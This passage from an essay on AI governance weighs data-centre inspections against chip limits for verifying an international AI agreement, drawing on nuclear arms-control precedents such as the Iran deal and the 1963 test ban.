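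He also describes a "last mile" problem. The United States and Israel agreed that Iran was enriching uranium but apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspectorate might likewise keep track of the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off an important safety feature. Some dangerous changes could take hours or even seconds, too fast for any settlement procedure, though Brundage says that others may take months and that nobody knows yet. He thinks the war might have been avoided if the 2015 deal had still been in force, since a longer breakout time leaves more room to negotiate. His argument therefore supports limiting chips as well as inspecting.

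Daley objects to the inspection itself. The records that show whether a training run stayed within the limit can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict access. The other side is then less sure of what it is seeing and asks for more access, which makes the first government more fearful. Better analysis by AI may make the problem worse, because it extracts more secrets from the same data.

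Technical analysis alone cannot settle how much access is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from the science. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed the inspections.

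Choussat and Khoja reply that governments have less to lose than they think. AI researchers change jobs often and publish much of their work, and spies can probably steal the rest, so foreign inspectors would add little to what already leaks. This argument is fairly persuasive for a company's training methods, but much less so for military computing, which governments guard more closely and which may run on the same chips. Exempting military sites would protect those secrets, but it would give a violator an obvious place to hide, as Syria's claims about its own military sites showed.

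A shorter timetable makes the conflict worse. To detect a training run and settle the dispute within 49 days, inspectors would need almost continuous data from inside the most sensitive buildings. If chip limits stretched the same run to four years, inspectors could manage with occasional visits and much less information, and governments would have less reason to refuse them.
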